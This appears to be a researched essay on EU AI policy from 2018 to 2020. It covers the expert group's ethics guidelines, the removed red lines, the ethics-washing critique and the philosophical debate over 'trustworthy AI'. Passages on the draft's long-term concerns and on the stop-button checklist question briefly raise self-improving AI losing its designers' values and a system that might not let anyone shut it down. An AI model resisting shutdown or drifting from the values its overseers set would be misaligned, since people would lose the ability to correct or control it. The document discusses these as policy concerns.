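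The Commission was now using the word "trust" for a much harder problem than electronic signatures or data protection. For an electronic signature, a certificate can settle whether a particular person signed a particular document. Data protection is broader, but it still concerns what an organisation does with personal data. Someone whose doctor uses AI may also want to know whether the diagnosis is right, whether the tool works as well for people like them as for others, and whose interests it serves, and no single certificate could settle all of these questions.

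The ethical side of the policy had a different source, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. On 9 March 2018 the group published a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems that proposed ethical principles based on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission said in the strategy that its planned guidelines would build on the group's work, but did not cite the group in support of any claim about trust and the use of AI. It did not fully connect ethics with trust until 2019, when it presented ethical principles as a way to win public acceptance and customers.

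### Why the Commission chose trust

Krarup and Horst explain EU policy on AI mainly as an attempt to build a single market for digital goods and services. They searched about 1,500 official EU documents that mention AI, dating from 1977 to 2021, and read 27 closely. The EU produced an average of 3.3 such documents a year up to 2014, and 529 in 2021. The word "market" appeared in the documents much more often than "ethics", but this alone is weak evidence because "market" is common in EU documents on any subject.

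Krarup and Horst's close reading is stronger evidence. They argue that the Commission tends to see new problems, including ethical ones, as market problems because the treaties give EU institutions broad powers to remove barriers within the single market. If Spain and Germany required different tests for the same medical software, a small Portuguese company would have to pass both to sell in both countries. Under common rules, it would need to pass only one. The Coordinated Plan, in which the Commission called it "of utmost importance to avoid market fragmentation", fits this account well. The Future of Privacy Forum had already read this concern as one of the main reasons for the strategy.

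The desire for a single market explains why the Commission wanted common rules, but it explains less well why the Commission talked about trust, since the risk of fragmentation would have justified common rules by itself. Common rules would let companies sell AI throughout the EU, and trust was supposed to create demand for it.

Other scholars put more weight on competition with the United States and China. Ulnicane's *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* names falling behind North America and Asia as one of the EU's main early concerns. It cites a McKinsey report written for a summit of EU leaders in September 2017, from which the Commission also took the investment figures in its strategy. Paul's *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024) examines how the AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. According to a University of Bergen summary,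 Paul studied policy documents and interviewed experts from the Commission and the expert group, and explains this approach as part of an attempt to create a European market that can better compete with the United States and China.

Paul's evidence is mainly about the structure of the later law, so it supports this explanation of the 2018 vocabulary only indirectly. The Commission's communications support it more directly. In the strategy's introduction, the Commission called trust essential for people and companies, then immediately added that the EU's approach "creates a competitive edge". By 2019 it was using the language of brands and trademarks. Europe was investing far less than its rivals, and a reputation for safe products may have looked like an advantage it already had. But the Commission gave no evidence that customers would choose ethical AI or pay more for it.

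For Hasselbalch, the policy was also a way to assert a European culture in technology, a "third way" between the United States and China. On this view, countries were competing over values as well as money and data, and the EU wanted its own values to shape how engineers design systems and handle personal data. Hasselbalch concedes that values were not a core part of the April 2018 strategy and dates the change to the expert group's work. The Commission had around 700 expert groups at the time and rarely devoted a communication to the work of one, but it agreed almost at once to do so for the ethics guidelines.

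European values therefore explain the turn to "trustworthy" in 2019 better than they explain the first appeals to trust, which came with the familiar argument for a digital market. Even within the expert group, the commitment to European values was hard to separate from the economic motive. At the group's first meeting, in June 2018, the chair said it was essential for Europe to shape AI to its own values and create "a competitive environment for investment in AI".

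Fear of public rejection is the simplest explanation, and the 2019 warning about reluctant citizens supports it. But the Commission listed more specific fears in the Coordinated Plan. Consumers wondered who would be responsible if an AI system made a wrong decision, and workers feared losing their jobs. Clear liability rules would help the consumers, but proof that a system is accurate and fair would do little for workers who expect to be replaced, because a system that works well is more likely to replace them.

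The European Commission wrote in its 2018 strategy that giving workers the chance to adapt and find new opportunities would be "crucial for people to accept AI". It also called on governments to ensure that the benefits were widely shared. People could accept AI on those terms without trusting any particular system, because they would have a job or an income to fall back on. In its 2019 communication on trust, the Commission mentioned the future of work only in passing.

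## The expert group's 2019 guidelines: what they require and what was taken out

The Commission left the ethical content of its policy to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). In nine months, the group's 52 members defined "trustworthy AI" and turned the definition into a list of questions for engineers. They also argued at length about which uses of AI to prohibit and about the dangers of kinds of AI that did not yet exist.

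### The members and their timetable

The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and governments. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the members came from 28 countries and 44% were women. The Commission deliberately mixed academics, civil society organisations and the companies that would have to apply the guidelines.

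Thomas Metzinger, the Mainz philosopher who had called for rational risk management at Parliament's 2017 event, joined the expert group to represent the European University Association. By his count, 23 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta include the industry associations and put the industry total at 26, half the group. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told them that industry dominated the group. She counted three representatives of the software company SAP, namely its own AI expert, the lobby association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

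These numbers matter less because the members did not vote. Their rules of procedure required them to adopt documents by consensus and allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could withhold their signature and publish a dissenting opinion, but none did. In Smuha's view, the rule prevented any set of stakeholders from imposing its views on the rest. But it also lets a determined minority keep things out, because everyone else has to decide whether a disputed sentence is worth risking the agreement. This power to block probably explains the changes to the text better than the number of seats does.

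The schedule added to the pressure. The group first met on 28 June 2018 and had to finish a draft by the end of the year and a final version by March 2019. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group, on digital change and the labour market, that had the same nine months but only nine members. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the AI group stopped discussing the policy recommendations because it feared finishing the guidelines late. It published the draft on 18 December, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations over six weeks, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

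### From principles to a checklist

The guidelines go from general to specific. They start with the components of trustworthy AI, then set out ethical principles, then requirements for AI systems, and finally an assessment list. The members changed every level between the draft and the final version:

| Level | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Ethical purpose, which included obeying the law; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
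| Principles | Beneficence; non-maleficence; autonomy; justice; explicability | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability |
| Requirements | Accountability; data governance; design for all; human oversight; non-discrimination; human autonomy; privacy; robustness; safety; transparency | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and the governance of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability |
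| Assessment list | Preliminary questions, with four worked cases to follow | A trial version for organisations to test |

"Explicability" means that people can find out how a system reaches its results and what its makers intend it to do.

The members made "lawful" a separate component because many commenters complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics. Companies are legally required to avoid certain kinds of discrimination, for example, but the draft could give the impression that doing so was a voluntary ethical choice. The group set up a small legal task force to find and remove such passages.

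The expert group removed beneficence, the duty to do good, from the principles. Smuha names it as one of the most controversial points but doesn't give the arguments. Part of the idea survived in the requirements. The European Commission's official summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), states that AI systems "should benefit all human beings, including future generations".

The requirement of human agency and oversight shows how the guidelines move from rights to principles to requirements. The group began with fundamental rights from the EU treaties and the Charter, including the freedom of the individual. It used these to derive the principle of respect for human autonomy, which means that people dealing with AI should keep control over their own decisions. Under the requirement based on this principle, AI should help people make informed decisions, and humans should oversee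 it "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command".

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. With a human in the loop, a nurse confirms each ranking before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software runs by itself while a nurse watches and steps in if something looks wrong. With a human in command, the managers decide whether and when to use the software, and might rule it out for children.

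At the last level, the hospital has to answer questions, which in the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) include whether humans can take control at each stage, who in the organisation is responsible for checking this, and whether a self-learning system has a "stop button". The group kept a question about a stop button in the final list. It also wrote in the draft that people at work should be free to depart from a system's recommendation, and that a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance.

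A hospital that had never considered who may overrule the software would learn something from these questions. But the hospital assesses its own answers, and the list sets no passing score. A nurse with twenty seconds for each patient might confirm every ranking, like the recruiters in the opening hypothetical, and the hospital could still truthfully answer that a human was in the loop.

The guidelines soon had influence outside the EU. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its own AI principles using the term "trustworthy AI", and 42 countries adopted them. Smuha finds the resemblance unsurprising, because several members of the EU group had also sat on the OECD's expert group.

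### The red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, originally had the job of defining red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, whatever the benefits. They held several workshops and proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

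According to Metzinger, the industry representatives then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure this happened. DigitalEurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the two journalists, so the published account of who removed the red lines comes from members who wanted to keep them.

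Klöver and Fanta point out that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines. Neither appears in the December draft either, so the two terms were already missing when the public consultation began. In the draft, the group discussed all four subjects as "critical concerns" and added that its members had not agreed on how serious they were:

| Proposed red line | What the December draft says |
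|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | They raise "fundamental ethical concerns" and could start an uncontrollable arms race, but could also reduce collateral damage. The group supports Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position. |
| Citizen scoring | General moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, especially if it is disproportionate. People scored in a limited area should have full information and, ideally, a way to opt out. |
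| Automatic identification | It raises strong concerns where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justifies it. Developers should find new ways for people to give real consent. |
| Covert AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and developers are responsible for ensuring it. |

The draft is inconsistent about scoring. A few pages earlier, in a passage on fundamental rights, the group wrote that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government," which amounts to a red line, although the group did not call it one.

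In the final version, the group still listed critical concerns, and it added a section on trade-offs because commenters had asked what to do when principles conflict. The group wrote that organisations should weigh conflicting principles against each other, but that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. Taken literally, this is wrong, since human dignity is one, but it is right about uses of AI, because the trade-off rule does not rule out any particular use.

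A city might, for example, want to score residents for good behaviour and use the scores to allocate public housing. A red line against citizen scoring would rule out the plan once someone recognised it as citizen scoring. Under the trade-off rule, officials who had already paid for the system would first have to decide whether it violates human dignity or only involves a trade-off between privacy and efficiency.

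The risk of banning legitimate uses was a reasonable argument against categorical bans, but it justifies defining red lines carefully rather than omitting them. The draft itself notes that automatic identification can help to detect fraud, money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and that schools already score their pupils. An undefined ban on "scoring" would cover school marks. Legislators later tried to define red lines carefully in the AI Act's prohibitions.

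Members of the group disagreed about weapons, partly over who should decide. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), Metzinger recalled that some members wanted Europe to stay out of a military AI race, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He also said industry had one good argument against high ethical standards, namely that research, investors and good scientists would move to countries with lower ones.

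That argument is weak against voluntary guidelines, because a company could have ignored any red line it disliked, but it is much stronger against a law. The industry members probably objected to the term because they expected legislators to adopt it, though none has said so publicly.

### The passage on long-term risks

In the AI HLEG draft, the last of the critical concerns is headed "Potential longer-term concerns". The group introduced it with a warning that the subsection was "highly controversial" among the members. It conceded that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and that concerns about the distant future were speculative. Harmful scenarios might be very improbable, it wrote, but in some cases the harm could be very great. It gave three examples and explained them in footnotes:

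- *Artificial consciousness* would be AI with subjective experience. It could suffer, possibly on a large scale, and people might have to grant it rights.
- *Artificial moral agents* would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. This could make it hard to keep humans responsible for what happens.
- *Self-improving artificial general intelligence* would be a system with broad abilities that builds a more powerful successor without supervision, which might then build another. Even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that the later ones kept them.

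The last of these is close to the warning about human control that Parliament cut from Mady Delvaux's resolution in 2017. It follows the same reasoning that Olle Häggström gave at Parliament's event that year. The group proposed very little from this reasoning. It wanted policymakers to keep such dangers in mind and fund research to reduce the uncertainty about them. It also wanted researchers working on self-improving AI to observe safety conditions and "the ethics of risk".

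The long-term passage also conflicted with the draft's executive summary, where the group stated that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole". In a footnote to the passage, the group wrote that science cannot calculate the probability of a "black swan", a very rare event with a large impact. No one can be sure that the benefits outweigh the risks without being able to calculate the probability of the worst outcomes.

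Klöver and Fanta report that the section "disappeared completely" from the final version, leaving only a footnote. According to the footnote, some members thought strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could be examples of long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta also report that two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no response from either.

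Smuha confirms that no point was more contentious, but does not mention any threats. The members debated artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting before they adopted the text. According to Smuha, most of them accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether these two were such risks.

Smuha's description fits the published guidelines better than "disappeared completely" does. They still contain a short paragraph on potential longer-term concerns, including the footnote with the disputed examples, in which the group called for regular assessments of those concerns. But the cut was still severe. The group removed the explanations of how an AI might suffer or lose its designers' values, along with the proposal to fund research into these questions, so someone who wanted to carry out the assessments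 would not learn from the guidelines how the danger might arise.

Floridi's objection was probably sincere. He had argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible. Someone who believes this can reasonably object to discussing such AI in a practical handbook, since an engineer checking a credit-scoring tool for bias can do nothing with a warning about superintelligence. But the guidelines were also advice to the Commission, which could fund research on the subject.

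In the public consultation, comments on artificial general intelligence were as divided as the group itself. One submission was Avin and Belfield's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. On the other side, the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology policy think tank, objected to the draft's generally negative tone. It feared this would put students off careers in AI and wrote that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". This argument is about the effects of discussing risks, so it would apply equally whether the risks were large or small.

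The subtitle of Klöver and Fanta's article credits industry with defusing the guidelines. That fits members' accounts of the red lines, but fits the long-term passage less well. Dignum and Floridi were academics, at Umeå and Oxford. Klöver and Fanta note that Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on ethics, but by then he had held his view for years. Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including artificial general intelligence, the divisions often did not follow the stakeholder groups. Bergmann, who helped draw up the red lines, worked for a company. The members also included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had co-founded Skype and the Cambridge centre where Avin and Belfield worked.

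Häggström, who was not a member of the group, writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he commented on the draft in January and worked with Metzinger on some passages towards the end of the process, but that none of this work reached the final text. He shared the disappointment of Metzinger, whom he quotes as saying that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

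The guidelines omit the case studies the expert group had planned, which would have adapted its checklist to medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. Smuha writes that the group ran out of time and persuaded the Commission to let organisations test the checklist instead.

The draft discussed long-term risk even though "Trustworthy AI" was already in its title, so the focus on trust did not rule out the subject. The members shortened the passage because they disagreed about whether the AI it described was realistic, and they needed everyone's consent. The framework also made the passage easy to shorten, since none of the requirements depended on it and nothing else had to change. Deleting privacy would have left a gap in the list of requirements and in the checklist.

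### Ethics washing

In April 2019 Metzinger published an opinion piece in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best document in the world on the subject. He describes them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and dismisses the idea of trustworthy AI as conceptual nonsense. In his view, the story about trustworthy AI was about developing future markets, and ethics debates served as decoration for an investment strategy.

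Metzinger called this ethics washing. He told university leaders in Paris that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. He also gave the example of the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, which Facebook financed. The term was already in use, for example in the subtitle of Wagner's essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger applied it to governments as well as companies, because politicians could also debate ethics instead of making rules.

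In the 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, he described the companies' behaviour as rational. They wanted voluntary commitments, he said, and some openly threatened to leave Europe if anyone regulated them. He had also failed to win support for many of his proposals, including a professorship in the applied ethics of AI at every European university.

Smuha replied that critics who disliked voluntary ethics were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had told the group to write non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. She added that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was reviewing some of them with AI in mind, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new rules. She also cited von der Leyen's promise to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office, and the group's own request for binding rules in its second document, less than three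 months after the guidelines.

Smuha had coordinated the group and had an interest in defending its work, while Metzinger had lost several arguments inside it and had reason to be bitter. But most of Smuha's points are easy to check, and they answer the claim that ethics replaced law. Both agreed that ethics was not enough. Metzinger wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised", and Smuha wrote that law and ethics were both necessary but neither was sufficient.

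Smuha's defence of the group's mandate does not excuse the Commission's choice to begin with voluntary guidelines. The group postponed its discussion of legislation when it set the recommendations aside in November 2018, and Klöver and Fanta thought the delay suited DigitalEurope and its members well. But the delay was short, and the group still published the recommendations in June 2019, when the Commission had wanted them.

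The guidelines may have affected the content of the law more than its timing. The European Commission later wrote that the concept of trustworthiness and the seven requirements "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". Companies that took part in the group therefore helped choose the starting point for the legislation, even if they didn't prevent it. This does not prove that they acted in bad faith, because an industry representative who sincerely believed that red lines were a mistake would have argued against them in the same way.

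### The 2019 recommendations and the 2020 checklist

The group published its 33 policy and investment recommendations on 26 June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting them. According to Smuha, the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in the guidelines. For AI that can significantly affect people's lives, it also asked the EU to consider requiring records that let others trace how a system works, audits, and oversight before anyone uses the system.

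Some of the proposed red lines returned as subjects for legislation, in the group's proposals on surveillance, citizen scoring and AI systems that identify themselves as AI. Smuha does not list artificial general intelligence among these subjects. The call for rules on the critical concerns could in principle have covered the long-term concerns too, but the group had not agreed on what those were, so legislators would have had little guidance.

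Organisations tried out the checklist from June to December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. In July 2020, at the end of its mandate, the group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, as a document and a prototype web tool. It also published a paper on applying its recommendations in the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and connected devices.

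The revised checklist follows the same seven requirements, none of which is about long-term risk. They do refer to future generations, but in the European Commission summary this means that AI systems should be sustainable and environmentally friendly.

The format also made long-term risk hard to include. Each organisation assesses its own system, so the checklist works best for faults that a developer can find and correct in one product, such as biased training data or a missing appeals procedure. A danger that comes from many laboratories building steadily more capable systems falls outside any one organisation's assessment.

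The question about the stop button comes closest to addressing the fear of losing control. A developer can answer it by showing that the button exists. The draft's footnote on self-improving AI raised the harder problem that a system might no longer have the values its designers gave it. A developer who took that problem seriously would also have to consider whether the system would let anyone press the button.

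## Can a machine be trustworthy? The dispute over the guidelines' central term

Thomas Metzinger's attack on the guidelines included an objection to their title. "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)," he wrote in the article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers had already made a similar objection in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a comment on the expert group's draft.

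The objection is older than the guidelines. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces it to Annette Baier and two later philosophers, Russell Hardin and Karen Jones. Jones wrote in 1996 that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". As an argument, it runs like this:

1. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, or on their accepting an obligation for which others can hold them responsible.
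2. Only something that people can trust in this sense can be trustworthy.
3. AI systems have no good will, and nobody can hold them responsible.
4. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy. Only people and their institutions can.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending the term has to reject a premise or show that the expert group meant something else by it. On this view, even a scanner that finds every tumour is not trustworthy, because trustworthiness, like bravery, is not a quality a machine can have, however well it works.

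### Ryan, Bryson and Metzinger

The most detailed version comes from Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, who compares three accounts of trust and asks whether AI could satisfy them:

| Account | What the person who trusts expects | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The other party will probably do the task | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | The other party will do it out of good will | AI cannot care that someone is counting on it |
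| Normative | The other party will do it because it ought to, and is open to blame if it fails | AI cannot be morally responsible |

People can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it is competent and be vulnerable if it crashes, but according to Ryan, they cannot sensibly feel betrayed by it. Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur will not run a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no choice.

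Ryan's argument depends on rejecting the rational account of trust, because AI meets that account's standard. Ryan gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour, but they do not trust him. Much regulation works the same way. When a company tests its products only because it fears a fine, the law has made the company reliable without making it trustworthy, and that may be enough for most customers.

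In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) bases trust on equality instead of good will. She defines it as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. She argues that only other software could be AI's peer, and software does not trust, so nobody can trust AI. Her second argument would hold even if people could trust machines. In *Posts in 2018*, a page on her website, she sums it up by saying that people ought to build AI for accountability, so that they would know who was at fault when something went wrong and would not need trust.

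Bryson (2021), in *Two minute statement on Just AI*, applies the same reasoning to governments and corporations. She argues that people should demand transparency from them, and accountability from individual humans with the power to change things. She reserves trust for ordinary people, who need room to make mistakes, whereas Metzinger and Ryan want people to direct their trust at the right people and organisations. Bryson's position is more demanding, and Onora O'Neill's point about auditors counts against it, because someone still has to trust whoever keeps and checks the records.

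Metzinger's version is shorter and more political. He argues that good, robust AI lets an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Better AI then makes things worse, as with the accurate software for finding employees who want to join a union. But in the interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger (2021) called the basic European idea exactly right and said that "ethically trustworthy technology" could set Europe apart from the United States and China. This is hard to reconcile with "conceptual nonsense", unless "ethically trustworthy technology" is shorthand for technology whose makers and owners deserve trust.

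### Who answers for the machine

The dispute matters to policymakers because it is about more than correct usage. Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy raises the status of the machine and lets its makers avoid responsibility for what it does. Some philosophers hold that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve blame for its actions. Ryan replies that a company remains responsible for what it chooses to sell, and that a car maker could not excuse a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, discusses accounts on which trust also creates an obligation. On these accounts, knowing that a patient trusts her gives a doctor a further reason to do her best, which a diagnostic program does not have.

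Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a score from a system labelled "trustworthy AI". When the applicant complains, the bank says it followed a trustworthy system, and the developer says the system learned the pattern behind the score by itself. If the regulator accepts both answers, nobody is held responsible for the refusal.

There is some evidence that AI weakens people's sense of responsibility. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI assistance. But the task compared people with and without AI assistance, so it does not show that the word "trustworthy" has this effect. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt argue that companies that monitor their workers already use the term "AI" to exert control without responsibility, much as the military can with "autonomous" weapons. If so, calling AI "trustworthy"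 may add little to a problem that the term "AI" already causes.

The guidelines do not excuse anyone from responsibility, since accountability is one of their seven requirements. Ryan quotes the expert group's demand for mechanisms to ensure responsibility before and after a system is in use. The danger is greater when people repeat the label "trustworthy" without the requirements. A law that specifies which company is liable for the damage would remove much of the danger, whatever people call the system.

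### The replies

One defence of the expert group is that it was not writing only about machines, since it asked for trustworthiness in "all actors and processes" around a system throughout its life. This defence does not dispute the argument's premises, only that its conclusion applies to the guidelines. It partly succeeds, because Ryan accepts that people can trust designers and organisations. But he points out that the group also listed the technology itself as something to trust, alongside the people and the wider social and technical system. The group acknowledged that people do not usually describe machines as trustworthy, but chose to do so anyway.

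The philosophers Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani go further and argue that people can trust a whole network of humans and artificial agents. They note that a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Their argument challenges the premise that AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, because it treats AI as part of something people can trust. Ryan answers that the example shows the opposite, because the passenger trusted the airline and not each of its parts. Ryan is right, since trusting an airline does not mean trusting its baggage belts.

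Other defenders reject the premise that trust requires good will or responsibility. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust, from research on organisations, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of what one expects from it. A programmer who lets an AI system change important code meets that definition. The definition is coherent, and the objection fails against anyone who uses it consistently. But "trustworthy" then comes close to meaning "reliable", and Ryan would ask why the expert group did not use that word.

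The group could fairly have replied that Ryan's proposed replacement, "reliable AI", leaves out part of what it wanted. A face-recognition system that works flawlessly in an illegal surveillance programme is reliable but not lawful, so the group would not call it trustworthy. "Lawful, ethical and robust AI" would have covered everything the group wanted without mentioning trust.

Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel challenge the premise about good will differently, objecting that people trust guide dogs, prostheses and institutions. The dog is a poor comparison, because it may well be attached to its owner. Metzinger and Ryan already allow for trust in institutions, so that example doesn't count against them. Only the prosthesis resembles software, but its wearer would probably blame the manufacturer if it broke.

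The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh sat on the expert group, though in 2020 he and Metzinger wrote that its few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". He suggests that machines may attract a "quasi-trust" when they seem like social beings. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, which seems the better description for policy because a chatbot that seems kind can attract trust whether or not it deserves any.

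The institutional reply is stronger. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, separates trust between people from the social trust that lets strangers deal with each other. A diner, for example, trusts the health code under which the cook works rather than the cook personally. Schneier says this confidence is only a matter of reliability and predictability. This common kind of trust therefore doesn't require good will, and inspections and penalties can support it. EU law tries to provide something close to this. But the equivalent of the health code for AI would be the rules and the people who enforce them. The reply explains how a law could create trust around AI, but it doesn't show that machines themselves can be trustworthy, which the critics deny.

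Some arguments for the official wording do not depend on the philosophy of trust. One is that public bodies should speak as the public does. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". This shows that the phrase is understandable, but it does not show that people know what they mean by it. A public body that adopts a popular but misleading expression may reinforce the mistake, and has less excuse for doing so than an advertiser would.

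Another argument relies on the law, which treats companies as persons with duties. If a company can breach someone's trust, perhaps an AI system could too. The European Parliament's 2017 idea of "electronic persons" would have supported this view, but the expert group's definition does not rest on it. Companies also have directors and assets, whereas software has no directors and would have money only if the law made someone provide it. Predicting that machines will one day have human qualities does not help either, because no reliable forecast shows when, or whether, they will, and the guidelines were for systems already on sale.

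Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, offer a political explanation of the term. They call it an "empty signifier", a phrase whose meaning is open enough for groups with different aims to unite behind it. Lawyers could support "lawful", ethicists "ethical" and industry "robust". On this account, every premise of the conceptual objection can be true and the term can still be useful. The explanation fits a group that needed consensus among 52 people. But it also supports criticism of the guidelines, because Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that industry's demands dominated the coalition.

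### Five meanings and many borrowers

Vagueness helped the term to spread. The five meanings that Stix lists are easier to tell apart with an example, such as a city's new self-driving buses:

- *People trust that the technology works properly and safely.* They expect the buses to brake in time.
- *The technology is worthy of the trust of those who use or encounter it.* The buses deserve the trust of passengers and of cyclists on the same road.
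- *Those people see it as trustworthy.* Passengers notice a certificate on the door.
- *Those people experience it as trustworthy.* After a month of smooth rides, passengers stop worrying.
- *The technology is worthy of everyone's trust.* The buses deserve the trust even of residents who never go near them.

A council that reports "trustworthy buses" might have evidence for any one of the five.

Guidelines also differ on who is supposed to trust whom. A survey of them by IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that some are meant to win the trust of society as a whole, while corporate ones are mostly meant to win the trust of customers. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, concern trust among researchers and developers.

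Stix does not blame the expert group for failing to define its term. On the contrary, she credits the EU with being the only government, as of 2022, to have tied its preferred label to clear and verifiable requirements. "Verifiable" is generous for a checklist without a passing score, but the definition was certainly fuller than those that followed. Her complaint is that other governments and organisations took the phrase and left the definition behind:

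| Document | How it uses the term | What became of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Trustworthiness as a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace" | Many of the expert group's requirements, but not all |
| G20 ministerial statement, 2019 | "Responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" | None; it refers to the OECD |
| Standards plan by NIST, the US standards agency, 2019 | "Reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI | None, though two of the words match the "robust" component |
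| US executive order on AI in the federal government, 2020 | In the title | No concrete definition |
| Joint EU-US statement, Pittsburgh, 2021 | A commitment to develop "trustworthy AI" | It refers to the OECD, not to the EU's own guidelines |

The last case is the most striking because the EU was one of the two parties and still cited someone else's version. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, also referred to trustworthiness in its recommendation on AI ethics. Four EU countries (Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands) used the concept in their AI policies.

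Stix compared American policy documents from before and after the expert group's draft of December 2018. Several of the later documents mentioned some variant of "trustworthy AI", but none of the earlier ones did. This suggests that the Americans took the phrase from the draft, though Stix concedes that they may have chosen it independently. The overlap in membership between the EU and OECD groups is better evidence of how the phrase could have spread.

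China's science ministry called for "controllability and trustworthiness" in its 2021 ethical norms, which do not mention the EU. The term "trustworthy" remains popular. In 2025, the British research programme Responsible AI UK published *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, although its own name uses "responsible" instead.

When Stix was writing, no law restricted who could call a product "trustworthy AI", so a company could advertise with the phrase without meeting any of the seven requirements. Stix suggests, not entirely seriously, adding a trademark sign to the original version. Three former members of the expert group founded an organisation called ALLAI, which also objected to how the word was used. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act mentioned the trustworthiness of people in its rule on social scoring, and ALLAI asked what a person's trustworthiness was supposed to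 be.

### Studying distrust instead

Freiman agrees with the critics about the concept but thinks they will not change how people use the word, because too many policymakers, engineers and investors use it and correcting them would waste ethicists' limited time. Later work supports this prediction. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophers still disagree about whether the concept of trust applies to AI, but notes that the guidelines strongly influenced how researchers made trustworthiness measurable.

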